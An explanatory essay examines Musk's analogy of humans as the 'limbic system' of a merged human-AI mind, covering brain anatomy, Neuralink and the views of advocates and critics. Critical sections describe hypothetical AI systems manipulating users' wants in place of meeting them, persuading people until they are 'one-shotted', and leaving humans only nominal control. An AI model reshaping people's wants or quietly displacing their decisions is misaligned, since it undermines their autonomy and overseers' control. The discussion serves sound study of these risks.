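# The analogy of humans as the limbic system of a human-AI mind

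## The three-layer picture of the mind and the question it raises

The claim that humans could serve as the limbic system of a combined human-AI mind compares the relationship that might hold between people and artificial intelligence to the one between older and newer parts of the human brain. Its best-known advocate is Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. In this picture, structures low in the brain produce drives, which are built-in wants such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. The cortex lies above them, is much more intelligent, and does much of its planning in the service of those drives. AI would be a third layer, more intelligent still, that serves the two below it. People would no longer do the hardest thinking, but they would still be the source of the wants it serves.

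In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk calls the top layer the tertiary layer and counts phones and laptops as an early form of it. He had already said in 2017, in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, that he hoped for an AI that would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. A merged mind is a human brain and an AI system that work together closely enough to act as one agent. The journalist Ashlee Vance reports in *The Merge* that people in Silicon Valley call the moment when this happens "the Merge".

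### Where the layers sit

The brainstem is the stalk at the bottom of the brain, where it meets the spinal cord. It controls breathing, heart rate and some reflexes. Just above it is the hypothalamus, which is about the size of a pearl. According to the American Stroke Association's *The Forebrain*, the hypothalamus controls hunger, thirst, body temperature, aggression and sex drive. Destroying one small region of it causes overeating, and destroying another causes loss of appetite, according to the hypothalamus entry in the medical reference work StatPearls (2024).

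The limbic system is a more loosely defined group of structures, under the cortex and above the brainstem, long associated with emotion, motivation and memory. The best known are the amygdala, which helps to process fear and other emotional responses, and the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. The limbic-system entry in StatPearls (2024) also includes the hypothalamus, but *Imaging the Limbic System in Parkinson's Disease* (Banwinkler, Theis and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers still disagree about which structures belong. This disagreement does not matter much for the outline of the analogy, because the analogy needs the lower layer to be a source of drives, and the hypothalamus is the obvious candidate for hunger and thirst whichever group it belongs to.

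The cortex is the outer sheet of the brain. It is about as thick as two or three stacked dimes, according to *Brain Basics*, a public guide from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke. Most of the brain's information processing happens there. Its folds let it fit inside the skull, though spread flat it would cover a square roughly 48 centimetres on a side. Its frontal lobes, behind the forehead, are heavily involved when a person plans a schedule or reasons through an argument.

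### One want, followed upwards

A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the person wants as a means to something else. Suppose a woman working late is hungry. She wants to eat, so she wants a table at a noodle place, and she wants her booking app to load so that she can reserve one. If a colleague walks in with a tray of dumplings, she no longer needs the booking, but she still wants to eat. A fair way to tell the two kinds of goal apart is to ask whether the person would still want the thing if it led to nothing else.

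(A biologist might object that eating is itself only a means to staying alive. That is a good explanation of why humans have hunger, but it does not describe what the woman is after. She is not trying to top up her fat reserves. She would like some noodles.)

Her hunger starts in the bottom layer. Hormones carry information about the body's energy reserves to the hypothalamus. Fat cells, for instance, release less of the hormone leptin as their stores run down, and a group of cells called AgRP neurons then pushes the animal towards food. Researchers can now trace in some detail, at least in mice, how that push becomes a motive. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) switched these neurons on with a drug that affects only cells engineered to respond to it. Meanwhile, they recorded dopamine in a brain region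 central to reward. Dopamine is a chemical signal that reflects how much a reward is worth to the animal.

The neurons produced no sustained rise in dopamine when no food was present, but they strongly increased the dopamine response to chow when it was in the cage. The boost applied only to food, and the response to cocaine fell. The response to an unfamiliar chocolate-flavoured pellet was modest at first and much larger once the mice had some experience of it. When the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons for just the first five minutes after food arrived, the mice ate less over the next half hour.

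The hunger neurons raise the value of things that the animal has already learned to treat as food, and do not seem to represent any particular dish. This result comes from mice, but Bacharach and colleagues cite earlier work in which fasting also strengthened people's reward responses to food. The result fits the division of labour in the analogy, with a simple want in the bottom layer and the detail learned elsewhere.

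In the woman's case, the middle layer supplies the detail. Her hypothalamus has no information about restaurants, so she relies on her cortex to remember the noodle place, recall that it fills up by eight, and work out that she had better book. The hunger comes first, and she makes the plan because of it. Animal research points the same way. The review *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* recounts that activating the hunger neurons sets off food-seeking behaviour that the animal has learned.

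Then she picks up her phone and enters a time, a place and a party of one in the booking app, which finds a free table and sends a confirmation. The app has no appetite of its own. It is carrying out a plan she made because she was hungry, and her hunger began in a pearl-sized piece of tissue in her brain. In the merged mind, an AI replaces the app and does far more. She might say only "dinner", or say nothing, and the system would choose the restaurant, book it, order ahead and send a car.

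The app belongs to a company, and restaurants may pay that company for a higher place in the list. The top layer can therefore serve both her hunger and the company's revenue, and she may not be able to tell from the screen how much it serves each.

### Reading from the brain and writing to it

Using a thumb on a touchscreen is a slow way to connect the second layer to the third. Neuralink aims to speed up this connection with a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both.

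Neuralink's current implant reads brain activity. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive one. A surgeon removed a circle of bone from his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the strip of cortex that plans and controls voluntary movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Hollie Silverman explains in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the software interprets the brain activity that accompanies an intended movement and turns it into a command for the computer. More than 30 people have now taken part in the company's studies. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared it to begin a pivotal trial, whose results can support a later application to sell a device, but the implant remains experimental.

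Writing goes in the other direction, with the device stimulating neurons to put something new into the brain. Neuralink's Blindsight is meant to do this for blind people by stimulating neurons in the visual cortex. In the 2017 Wait But Why essay, the writer Ramez Naam imagined a interface that could make its owner sleepy or hungry on a schedule and reduce sugar cravings on request. The same essay includes the worry that a hacker could use such a device to change what people think or how they vote without their knowing. Both scenarios involve devices that do not exist.

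An implant that only reads would let the hungry woman book the table by intending to. If it could also write, the machine could alter her wants, making her hungrier, less hungry, or suddenly keen on the place next door.

Even if an implant can only read her brain, the AI can still send information down to it through her eyes and ears. A photograph of a steaming bowl reaches her visual cortex, and her hypothalamus receives signals about what the cortex perceives. An AI that reads her brain through an implant and talks to her through a screen therefore has a two-way connection.

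### What the top layer can do to the bottom one

The cortex is smarter than the hypothalamus but still ends up working for it, partly because it cannot freely redesign it. The woman can skip dinner, distract herself, or drink a glass of water. But she cannot simply decide to stop getting hungry in the evenings, or to hunger for something other than food. Her cortex has to plan around wants that it did not choose and cannot swap for easier ones.

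There is no obvious reason why the same limit should hold one layer up. An AI system that had handled the woman's messages, meals and diary for years could build a detailed model of her. It could predict what she would want before she knew it herself, and learn which pictures, phrases and times of day tend to shift her wants, and in which direction. If its designers built it to keep her satisfied, it could either find her the dinner she wants or get her to want the dinner that is easiest to supply. The cortex is mostly limited to the first method, but the AI may be able to use both, and an instruction only to keep her satisfied does not rule out the second.

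Musk has also made a prediction that fits awkwardly with his analogy. Futurism reported that he wrote in a post on X that AI would "one-shot the human limbic system". In video game slang, to one-shot something is to defeat it with a single hit, but in his analogy the limbic system is the part of the merged mind that is supposed to be in charge of wanting.

The three-layer picture raises the question of what happens to the human role when the AI can reshape the wants it serves. A diagram of the layers might still look right, with human wants at the bottom and machine intelligence at the top, but it would not show where those wants came from.

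### Four meanings of "supplying the goals"

Part of the difficulty is that the phrase "supplying the goals" covers four jobs. One person often does all four in one evening, so it is easy to miss that they can be separated.

There is having the want. The woman is hungry, and dinner is for the sake of that hunger and nobody else's.

One task is to make the want specific. Hunger alone isn't enough to choose a restaurant. Someone has to turn it into requirements, such as noodles without peanuts, not too expensive, at half past seven.

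After she eats, she judges the result, finding the meal good or bad, enough or too little. If the app asks for a rating, she gives one.

She can also revise the want itself. She may decide she would rather be someone who eats less meat, or who does not need a large meal at nine at night, and start working to change what she will feel like eating next month.

In everyday life, different people often hold these jobs. A baby feels the hunger and judges the milk, but a parent spells out what the baby wants. A regular who tells the chef to bring whatever is good tonight has handed over the specification but kept the other jobs. A restaurant critic judges meals for readers whose hunger the critic never feels. Someone who starts an appetite-reducing drug because a doctor insisted still feels any hunger that remains, but shares the decision to revise it with the doctor.

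The hypothalamus has, or at least produces, the want for food. It also roughly judges the result, because one of its regions registers fullness and eating then tails off. It doesn't spell out the want in detail or consider whether hunger is a good thing to have. If humans were to an AI exactly what the hypothalamus is to the cortex, they would keep the cravings and a rough sense of whether those cravings had gone away, and the AI would do the rest. Most people who hear that humans will be the source of will in a merged mind probably imagine a much larger role, including some say over what the wants become.

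Revision is also the job that most affects the other three. If an AI changes what the woman wants, she still has the want and can still spell it out in her own words. She can still judge the meal and sincerely report that it was just what she felt like. A check on any one of those jobs would show her still doing it.

There are three views of what would happen to the human part of a merged mind. Musk and other advocates of merging hold that humans would remain the source of its will, and AI would supply the intelligence to carry that will out. Critics hold that humans would keep this role in name only, while the AI in effect decided what they wanted. A third view is that the outcome depends on how engineers join the two parts, above all on what each can read and change in the other.

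## The case that humans would stay the source of will

Musk was already comparing AI to a layer of the brain in 2016, at the Code Conference in California. He worried that people would become like house cats to a much cleverer AI, Business Insider reported, and his preferred remedy was to give the brain an AI layer of its own. According to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert ‘neural laces’ into our brains* (2016), which has the fullest version of the remark, he imagined a digital layer above the cortex that would work "symbiotically" with the rest of a person, as the cortex does with the limbic system. He called the hardware a neural lace and thought it might reach the neurons through the veins and arteries. Later that week he tweeted that creating a neural lace was what really mattered for symbiosis with machines, according to Hoffman's *Elon Musk Thinks A.I. Will Take Over*.

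Symbiosis means living together, without implying that either partner is in charge. A clownfish and an anemone are symbiotic, for example, but neither controls the other. At this stage Musk was claiming only that a clever layer and a simple one can coexist.

In 2017 Elon Musk went further, telling Tim Urban, who writes Wait But Why, that the more separate AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. If the symbiosis were tight enough, he said, AI would not be "other", because "it would be you". Urban explains the idea with hunger. Hungry people say "I'm hungry", not that their limbic system is hungry. In the same way, someone whose AI layer had just solved a problem would say "I got it", and disagreeing with that layer would feel like being undecided. Urban admits that he could think of it this way only briefly before he went back to imagining a separate voice in his head.

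In remarks collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk’s*, probably from Joe Rogan's podcast in 2018, Musk said that people may think their thinking part runs things, but mostly the limbic system does, and most of the cortex's computing power goes into keeping the limbic system happy. In a 2019 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, he said that "the dumb thing controls the smart thing." He added that the limbic system has no idea what the cortex is doing and is just hungry, tired or angry and passes the impulse up. He found this encouraging because if two such unequal parts already work well together in every human head, perhaps a third and far more intelligent one could join them.

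When Musk returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024, Fridman asked what use humans would be to a superintelligent species. Musk replied that there was "some argument for humans as a source of will". The limbic system would provide a reason to do anything at all, and the cortex and then the tertiary layer would work on it. In a benign scenario, he said, the AI might simply be trying to make the human limbic system happy.

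Over eight years, Musk's claim grew from humans coexisting peacefully with AI to humans nearly commanding it, though he hedged throughout. In 2019 he said only that the chance of Neuralink letting people merge with AI was above zero, and some of his remarks in 2025 and 2026 went against the claim.

### Fridman's objection

Musk's favourite evidence for the limbic system's authority is the enormous amount of thought people put into having sex with no intention of having children. He counts dating apps as part of the tertiary layer's contribution to this effort. Fridman objected that human will is more complicated, since people also want power, but Musk said he thought that was limbic too. Fridman then suggested that people want to relieve suffering, and Musk granted that some do. When Fridman asked whether such motives could give an advanced AI its objective, Musk agreed that there are "fairly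 cerebral" goals as well. His example was understanding the nature of the universe, which greatly interests him and, he hoped, would interest the AI.

This concedes more than Musk seemed to notice. If curiosity about the universe is cerebral, then some human goals do not come from the limbic system in any simple way. And if an AI could share that curiosity, it would have an interest of its own to pursue, whether or not the results pleased any human limbic system. This does not necessarily defeat the case for merging, but its defenders would do better to speak of human wants in general than of the limbic system.

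### The argument in steps

Musk has never set these remarks out as a formal argument, but they fit together as one:

1. Intelligence by itself wants nothing. It needs a goal from somewhere else.
2. In the human brain, the cleverer part already serves the simpler part.
3. A fast enough link would make an AI part of the person.
4. So the person's wants would direct the AI, much as hunger directs the cortex.

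The idea that intelligence has no desires of its own goes back at least to *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), in which the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By reason he meant working out what is true and what leads to what. A merchant adds up his accounts correctly because he wants to know what he owes, but the total would be the same if he did not care. Similarly, a route planner can find the quickest way to the airport or to the edge of a cliff, and nothing in the calculation favours either destination.

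Hume's account also answers Fridman. Hume counted benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children as passions, along with appetites such as hunger. He called some of them calm passions, and thought that people mistake them for reason because they cause so little disturbance. Wanting to relieve suffering would therefore be a passion too. A merged mind on Hume's model would take its direction from everything its human half cares about, which is much more attractive than taking it from cravings alone.

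But Hume allowed that reason can change what people want by changing what they believe. A person may long for a fruit because they believe it is delicious, and stop longing for it when somebody convinces them that it is not. Anyone who supplies a person's beliefs can therefore strongly influence what they want. Hume was also describing a single mind, so his dictum gives no reason to expect that an AI attached to that mind would lack passions of its own. An AI that came out of training with a goal would have a passion in the sense that matters here, whether or not it felt anything. Musk told Urban he feared that separate AIs might be optimising for things contrary to human interests.

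The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a different kind of support in *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists ways to ensure that a very powerful mind has acceptable motives. One of them, augmentation, is to start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent. A decent person already cares about the right sorts of things, including many that nobody has managed to write down. If that person became vastly more capable and stayed decent, engineers would not have to write down what people care about in enough detail for a machine to act on it.

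Bostrom was wary of the idea because a mind's motives might change as it became more intelligent, and a human brain is hard to inspect for such changes. The outcome of augmentation also depends on who is chosen at the start. Still, the idea is probably the best reason to prefer a merged mind to a purely artificial one. It does not need the limbic analogy, because it starts with a whole human being, including the cortex.

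### The bandwidth argument

Musk argues that bandwidth, the amount of information a connection can carry each second, would make an AI part of a person in a way that a laptop is not. In 2016 he said that people are "output bound", meaning that they can take in a great deal through their eyes but can send information out only as fast as they can talk or type.

In the 2024 interview, Musk estimated that human output averages less than one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens in a day. A token is roughly a short word, and he counted each one as a single bit. That is too low, so a talkative person may manage a few bits per second. The correction makes little difference next to his figure for AI, which is terabits, or trillions of bits, per second. At one bit per second, a person would need more than 31,000 years to send what a one-terabit-per-second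 machine sends in a second. Musk said that for the AI, talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree", and that even a friendly AI would get bored waiting.

He said that much of the brain's work goes into compressing ideas into a few syllables, which a listener then has to unpack, and that a good deal is lost in the process. He hoped that Neuralink might reach a megabit per second in about five years. That would be faster than anyone can speak or type, but a person would still need eleven and a half days to send as much as the machine can in one second.

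Bostrom had already doubted that this required implants. In *Superintelligence*, he pointed out that the retina can send the brain nearly ten million bits per second and that the visual cortex interprets them. This is a good argument against using an implant to get information into the brain, but a weaker one against Musk, who complains mainly about getting information out.

A fast link would help with some of what people mean by supplying the goals. The hungry woman needs almost no bandwidth to want dinner or to say so. She needs much more to tell the AI exactly what sort of dinner she wants, look over the forty places it has considered, and stop it before it books the wrong one. With a slow link, she can do little more than say she wants dinner and judge the meal. Musk also noticed a drawback to faster links. Having to put a thought into few words forces people to work out what matters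 most in it, and he expected people with faster links to become more long-winded.

### Speed and authority

None of this shows that the person would be in charge. A passenger with a headset link to the cockpit can ask the pilot to turn left as often as they like, but the pilot still decides whether to turn. A faster link between the person and the AI also gives the AI more chances to influence the person.

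Musk's own account of the brain makes this problem worse for him. If the limbic system rules the cortex, it does so by sending very simple messages and without understanding the reply, so its authority cannot come from rich communication. A better explanation is that the cortex cannot redesign the wants it serves. More bandwidth between the woman and an AI would not stop the AI from redesigning her wants, and might make that easier if the link could write to her brain.

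Advocates have two replies. The more modest one is that speed is necessary but not sufficient, because nobody can direct a system that finishes before they can give an instruction. Musk came close to this in 2017, when Urban pointed out that a merged person would still think far more slowly than a computer. Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct". This reply seems right, but it only makes bandwidth a reason to hope for control and doesn't explain how humans would have it.

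A bolder reply is that it is a mistake to ask whether humans would have authority over the AI. People don't ask whether their cortex obeys them, because it is part of them, and an AI layer would be too. This reply works only if being part of a person settles whose wants count, which is a separate question.

In 2019 Musk said that the machine side of the link is far more malleable than the brain, so the machine would have to do most of the adapting. He was talking about how electrodes and neurons learn to exchange signals. An advocate might use the remark to argue that the machine would also adapt to the person's wants, but a machine can adapt very closely to a brain's signals while the person's preferences drift.

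### Billions of pairs

Musk also has a political argument for merging. He told Axios' *Elon Musk* in 2018 that he wanted to democratise intelligence so that governments and large corporations would not monopolise it in purely digital form. In the Wait But Why interview, he looked forward to billions of human-AI pairs making decisions about the future together. He said there would be no problem if everyone came from Krypton, but there would be one if only one person were Superman and had Hitler's personality.

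Musk thinks cost would not stop people from merging, because they would earn so much more afterward. The future would then be what he called the "sum of human will". He does not explain how to add up the wills of people who want incompatible things. Perhaps he means only that no single will would prevail. That claim is more defensible, because billions of people with comparable powers could check one another, whereas no one could check a person who alone had a superintelligence.

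That depends on the pairs being separate. As Urban describes it, the AI half would be a customised system in the cloud, so somebody else would be running it. The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, complained in March 2026 remarks on Civic AI that there are at most about twenty models, which "really are more like three of them". If a billion people merged with three models, each pair would have a different human half, but a fault or bias in one model would reach hundreds of millions of people at once. Even if power were spread equally among the pairs, that would not settle whether the human or the AI controlled each one.

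### Other advocates of merging

Buterin favours merging humans with AI, for reasons that have little to do with the limbic system. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argues that people have to choose deliberately which technologies to develop, because pursuing profit will not by itself lead to the right ones. FXStreet (2023) reports that he saw brain-computer interfaces as a way to shorten the loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and to let people keep "meaningful agency" over the world.

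He gave his reasons at more length on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. Even if superintelligent AI neither kills everyone nor props up a dictatorship, he said, people would still be pets, with no say over where the universe goes. He believed that some kind of superintelligence is going to run the world and would like it to be human, and he thought people should explore perhaps ten different routes to that.

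The host, Rob Wiblin, was sceptical. He said that someone who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would not build a machine around a bird, because the bird would only slow it down. He argued that the competition that pushes people to adopt AI would also push them to drop the human half. Buterin replied that intelligence is harder to specify than flight. He said that much of what makes people successful is their skill at politics, deception and seeing through deception, which human brains evolved for. Developers also build AI out of what people have written and filmed, so it already has a good deal of the human in it. He admitted that this might hold only in the short term, and that competition could eventually eliminate whatever is human.

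Unlike Musk, Buterin wants the human half to do some of the thinking, and his defence against Wiblin depends on that thinking being useful. He also thinks that many people would hate to be merely looked after, and points to multimillionaires who keep working when they could retire in comfort. In Musk's benign scenario, the AI is trying to make the human limbic system happy, which for Buterin would be uncomfortably close to keeping humans as pets.

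Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, does not use the limbic picture either. In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, he wrote that merging is probably the best case, because two species that both want to dominate the planet are bound to come into conflict. He thought it would be better to have one team whose members all care about one another. The merge could involve plugging electrodes into people's brains, he wrote, or people could just become very close friends with a chatbot. In June 2025 he still wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar. The Nation (2026) contrasts the 2017 post with his statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people".

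In 2017, Altman thought the merge had already begun, but his evidence counts against the view that humans will supply its will. He wrote that phones direct what people do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. He found the algorithms very hard to resist and was addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. If this is an early form of the merged mind, the AI layer is already driving the human layers below it.

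On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, considered a future in which everyone has an AI that does their bidding. It earns their money, argues for their interests in politics, and sends them a short report. The person reads it and says, "Great, keep it up." Sutskever called this precarious because the person no longer takes part in anything. His solution, which he said twice that he did not like, was for people to become part AI through "some kind of Neuralink++". The person would then understand whatever the AI understood, and so would be fully involved in the AI's situation.

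The host, Dwarkesh Patel, brought up the layers of the brain and wondered whether they were a success story for alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. He suggested that the brainstem pushes people towards successful mates, while the cortex works out what success means today. Sutskever was impressed by how reliable such desires are but found their mechanism mysterious. Evolution could fairly easily connect a pleasant smell to a reward, but no sensor detects social standing, and he knew of no good hypothesis for how the genome makes people care about it. Engineers therefore don't yet know what mechanism they would need to copy.

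Sutskever wants people to merge with AI so that they understand what it does, because he does not trust an arrangement in which they only approve the results. He did not use the limbic comparison to argue for this, and it would have fitted his proposal badly, since in Musk's version the limbic system stays in charge without understanding anything the cortex does.

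## The case that the role would be real only in name

In Sutskever's example, a person reads a short report and tells the AI to keep going. That person still sets the goals, but only in name. Critics of the limbic analogy expect a human merged with an AI to end up in the same role.

This worry is much older than brain implants. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) compared clever machines to slaves. He wrote that slavery, apart from its cruelty, contradicts itself because owners want slaves to be both intelligent enough to help them and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that a Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have run his master's life rather than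 carried out his wishes.

Wiener thought some machines were already slipping out of control in a small way, because the draughts programs of his day could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. But the programmers wanted a program that won, so this was hardly disobedience. The comparison with the Greek slave is also weak, because the slave presumably wanted things for himself, such as comfort or freedom. An advocate of merging can say that an AI with no wants of its own would have no reason to behave like him.

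Humans could lose the role even if the AI had no ambitions of its own. The AI might fill in so much detail that the original want hardly affects the result. It might predict wants so well that nobody bothers to ask people what they want. Or it might find it easier to change a want than to satisfy it.

### Filling in the detail

Suppose the woman who wanted noodles tells her AI to keep her healthy. It could draw up several plans, all of them reasonable.

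The AI could aim for her to live as long as possible. She would then give up her bicycle, eat lightly, and move to a quiet town with clean air and a good hospital. It could aim for strength and stamina, so she would live near the mountains, race up them, and accept an occasional torn ligament. It could aim to catch disease early, so she would have scans every few months and take preventive drugs, some of which would make her feel slightly ill. Or it could aim for her to feel well. She would get treatment when something hurt, and otherwise nobody would mention illness to her, because scans turn up harmless oddities that would keep her awake worrying.

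She cannot follow all of these plans. Mountain racing conflicts with avoiding falls, and she couldn't have a scan every few months without thinking about illness. Each plan would give her a different home, different friends and probably a different death. Yet after ten years on any of them, the AI could truthfully report that it had kept her healthy, and she might well agree.

We can roughly measure how much she and the AI each decide. Suppose the AI can see 1,024 ways to run her life, and 128 of them would keep her healthy in some ordinary sense. Her request cuts the options to an eighth, which takes three bits of information, as much as three yes-or-no answers can provide. The AI then picks one of the 128 plans, which takes seven bits. If a smarter AI can see about a million plans, and an eighth of them would keep her healthy, her request still contributes three bits but the AI's choice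 now contributes seventeen.

These numbers are invented, and bits do not measure importance. Her three bits may rule out every plan that would kill her by age fifty. Still, the AI decides more when it can think of more options.

Wiener used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" to show what can go wrong with a short request. A man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards he learns that machinery at the factory where his son works has killed the son, and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure they give a machine the purpose they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". But the father would have rejected that way of granting his wish if anyone had shown it to him first. The woman might accept any of her health plans, so there is no mistake to catch, yet the AI still decides where she lives.

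An advocate can answer that good help works this way. People who hire an architect don't choose the screws, and they don't feel that the architect has taken over their house. They lose nothing by leaving the details they don't care about to the architect. Where the woman does care, she could look through the plans, reject the quiet town and keep her bicycle.

This is a good reply as long as she can understand the options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that with a superintelligent AI she often could not. He wanted to illustrate a servant with options that its master could never have thought of. No human can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he wrote a series of fictional memoirs by humans who work for ants.

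In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, drop them beside the colonies, and spear them, usually before they have eaten many ants. The ants would think this worse than having no humans, but they have no concept of an anteater farm and so could not have ruled one out. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they cannot make an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. Like the ants, the woman would have to either restrict her AI to plans she can check, and do without most of what it could do for her, or let it use plans she cannot check.

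Conitzer leaves merging out of his argument by assuming "no cyborgs". Advocates could reply that an ant with a human brain attached might understand anteater farms. This reply suits Sutskever's version of merging better than Musk's, which does not require the lower layer to understand the upper one. Conitzer also considers that AI might end up only somewhat cleverer than people, who could then follow its plans with enough effort and help, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that.

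### Knowing the answer already

Even a want the woman could state in full may stop mattering once her AI can predict it. At first it asks her every evening what she would like for dinner. After a few months its guess matches her answer 98 times in 100, and on the other two evenings she usually wishes she had taken its suggestion. Her answers now change almost nothing, so she turns the question off. The AI never overrules her, but she later turns off its questions about clothes, then holidays, then which charities to support and which candidate to vote for.

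Speed would push her the same way. Wiener noted that people may be free to criticise a machine but do so too late to make any difference. He imagined a factory that makes as many bottles as it can, and an owner who goes bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to competitors that hand more decisions to AI. Individuals could face the same pressure, since somebody else's AI may take a flat while the woman's AI is still asking her about it.

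Kulveit and colleagues describe how this might look in politics. Politicians would still officially make the decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the current law is. Citizens would still vote and "nominally" hold sovereignty, but they and the politicians would have little to do with the important decisions.

The best answer to this is that an AI can obey a person by accurately forecasting what she wants. If the woman had woken up wanting dumplings, the AI would have forecast dumplings, so her want still determines her dinner even if she never mentions it. Long-married couples order for each other on the same basis. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests faithfully while remaining competitive.

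The answer works for dinner, provided that the AI gives way when she objects and does not dismiss the objection as a passing mood. It works less well when she has no settled preference for the AI to predict. People often find out what they want by having to choose. Someone wondering whether to emigrate may argue about it for months before she has a real preference, and if her AI tells her what she wants in the first week, she may never form one of her own.

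Conitzer takes this much further in his last memoir. The humans have set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which works out what ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. The council gave up asking the ants long ago. After some controversy, it decided that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop quickly. The narrator is a lowly engineer on the ant spaceship.

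Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want in such a case, because ants that could grasp the question would be very different creatures. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would mostly be following its own opinion of what is good for ants. A forecast can therefore stand in for the woman's choice of dinner, but it is a poor substitute for her choice among possibilities that no human has ever considered, which are a large part of the reason for wanting a superintelligence.

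### Changing the want

Suppose a woman wants to eat at a noodle place that is full until Thursday. The AI could spend an hour looking for cancellations and pay somebody £40 to give up a table. Or it could show her three photographs of the dumpling place next door when she is hungriest. If she would be equally content either way, an AI that considers only her contentment and the time and money spent will show her the photographs.

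Talking her out of bigger wants could save much more. A house by the sea, or a real say in how her country is run, may be far harder to provide than noodles but not much harder to talk her out of wanting.

Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar worry about economies, states and cultures rather than merged minds. They point out that culture "actively shapes" what people want as well as reflecting it. Until now, culture has needed people to pass it on, so a custom that badly damaged its followers tended to disappear along with them. Once AI systems can create and spread ideas without human help, a harmful idea can keep spreading even if it damages the people who adopt it. In one of their extreme scenarios, AI-made content becomes so compelling that it can reliably override people's judgment and values. They argue that society can drift away from human interests without any AI plotting against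 people, even while each system successfully does what its instructions require.

Their argument also exposes a weakness in the limbic analogy. They think economies and states have served people fairly well largely because neither could run without people. The cortex depends on the rest of the body in the same way. If it permanently suppressed the hunger signals from the hypothalamus, the body would starve and the cortex would die with it. An AI in a data centre does not need the woman to eat, so it lacks that reason to leave her appetite alone.

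*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenarios for society, notes that they share the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while humans lose power. That may be too simple, since a society with failing institutions might also fail to keep building better AI. The case of the dumpling photographs does not depend on that assumption, because it requires only one AI that is already good at persuasion.

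Musk has written about the limbic system as if developers could adjust it. In his August 2025 post, he predicted that AI would "one-shot" the limbic system and that it would also increase the birth rate, adding that "we're gonna program it that way." He did not explain how, and Futurism found it hard to see how people falling for chatbots would have more children.

For Musk, sex is the best evidence that the limbic system is in charge, so a plan to program the birth rate bears directly on his analogy. In the post, developers decide that there should be more babies, and the AI acts on people until they have them. The source of will would then be whoever Musk meant by "we". He may have been joking, or he may have meant that AI would serve people's wants by helping those who already want children to find partners and afford a family, although "one-shot" doesn't usually mean helping someone.

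On 19 October 2026, Musk later posted that "super persuasive super intelligences" might one-shot people and added, "I might be one of them," according to EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026). He did not define the term or say that he meant AI, though it is hard to think what else he could have meant. If he is right, even the people who program the AI cannot be sure of keeping their own wants.

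An advocate might reply that nobody chooses their wants from scratch. Parents, friends and advertisers shape them, and a woman who learns to love opera from a friend has not lost control of her life. The advocate might add that if the AI is part of the woman with the photographs, she is changing her own wants, as people do when they train themselves to like vegetables. But those people know what they are doing and have decided to do it, while she thinks she has just noticed a nice dumpling place.

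It would be better to give the AI a goal that it cannot reach by making people easier to please. Musk suggested one on a *Tablet* magazine podcast in December 2026, where he said that AI could aim to maximise humanity's overall freedom of action, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). An AI with that goal would gain nothing by making the woman content with dumplings, because its success would depend on whether she could have had the noodles. This removes one reason to change her wants, but it doesn't protect them, since a woman who has lost all interest in noodles is still free to order them. The goal would also have been chosen by developers, not by anyone's limbic system.

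### From source of will to bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts, hands over control, and then does nothing until the next restart. In August 2014, Musk tweeted that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he was presenting the same role as a possible success, in which humanity would spread superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still had concerns about safety.

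The image of humans as a bootloader for superintelligence is incompatible with the limbic one, because a bootloader only has to work once, while a limbic system has to keep working for as long as the brain does. A superintelligence that humans had started up in this way might be fond of them, but it would not need their wants for anything, so humans would not have even a nominal role.

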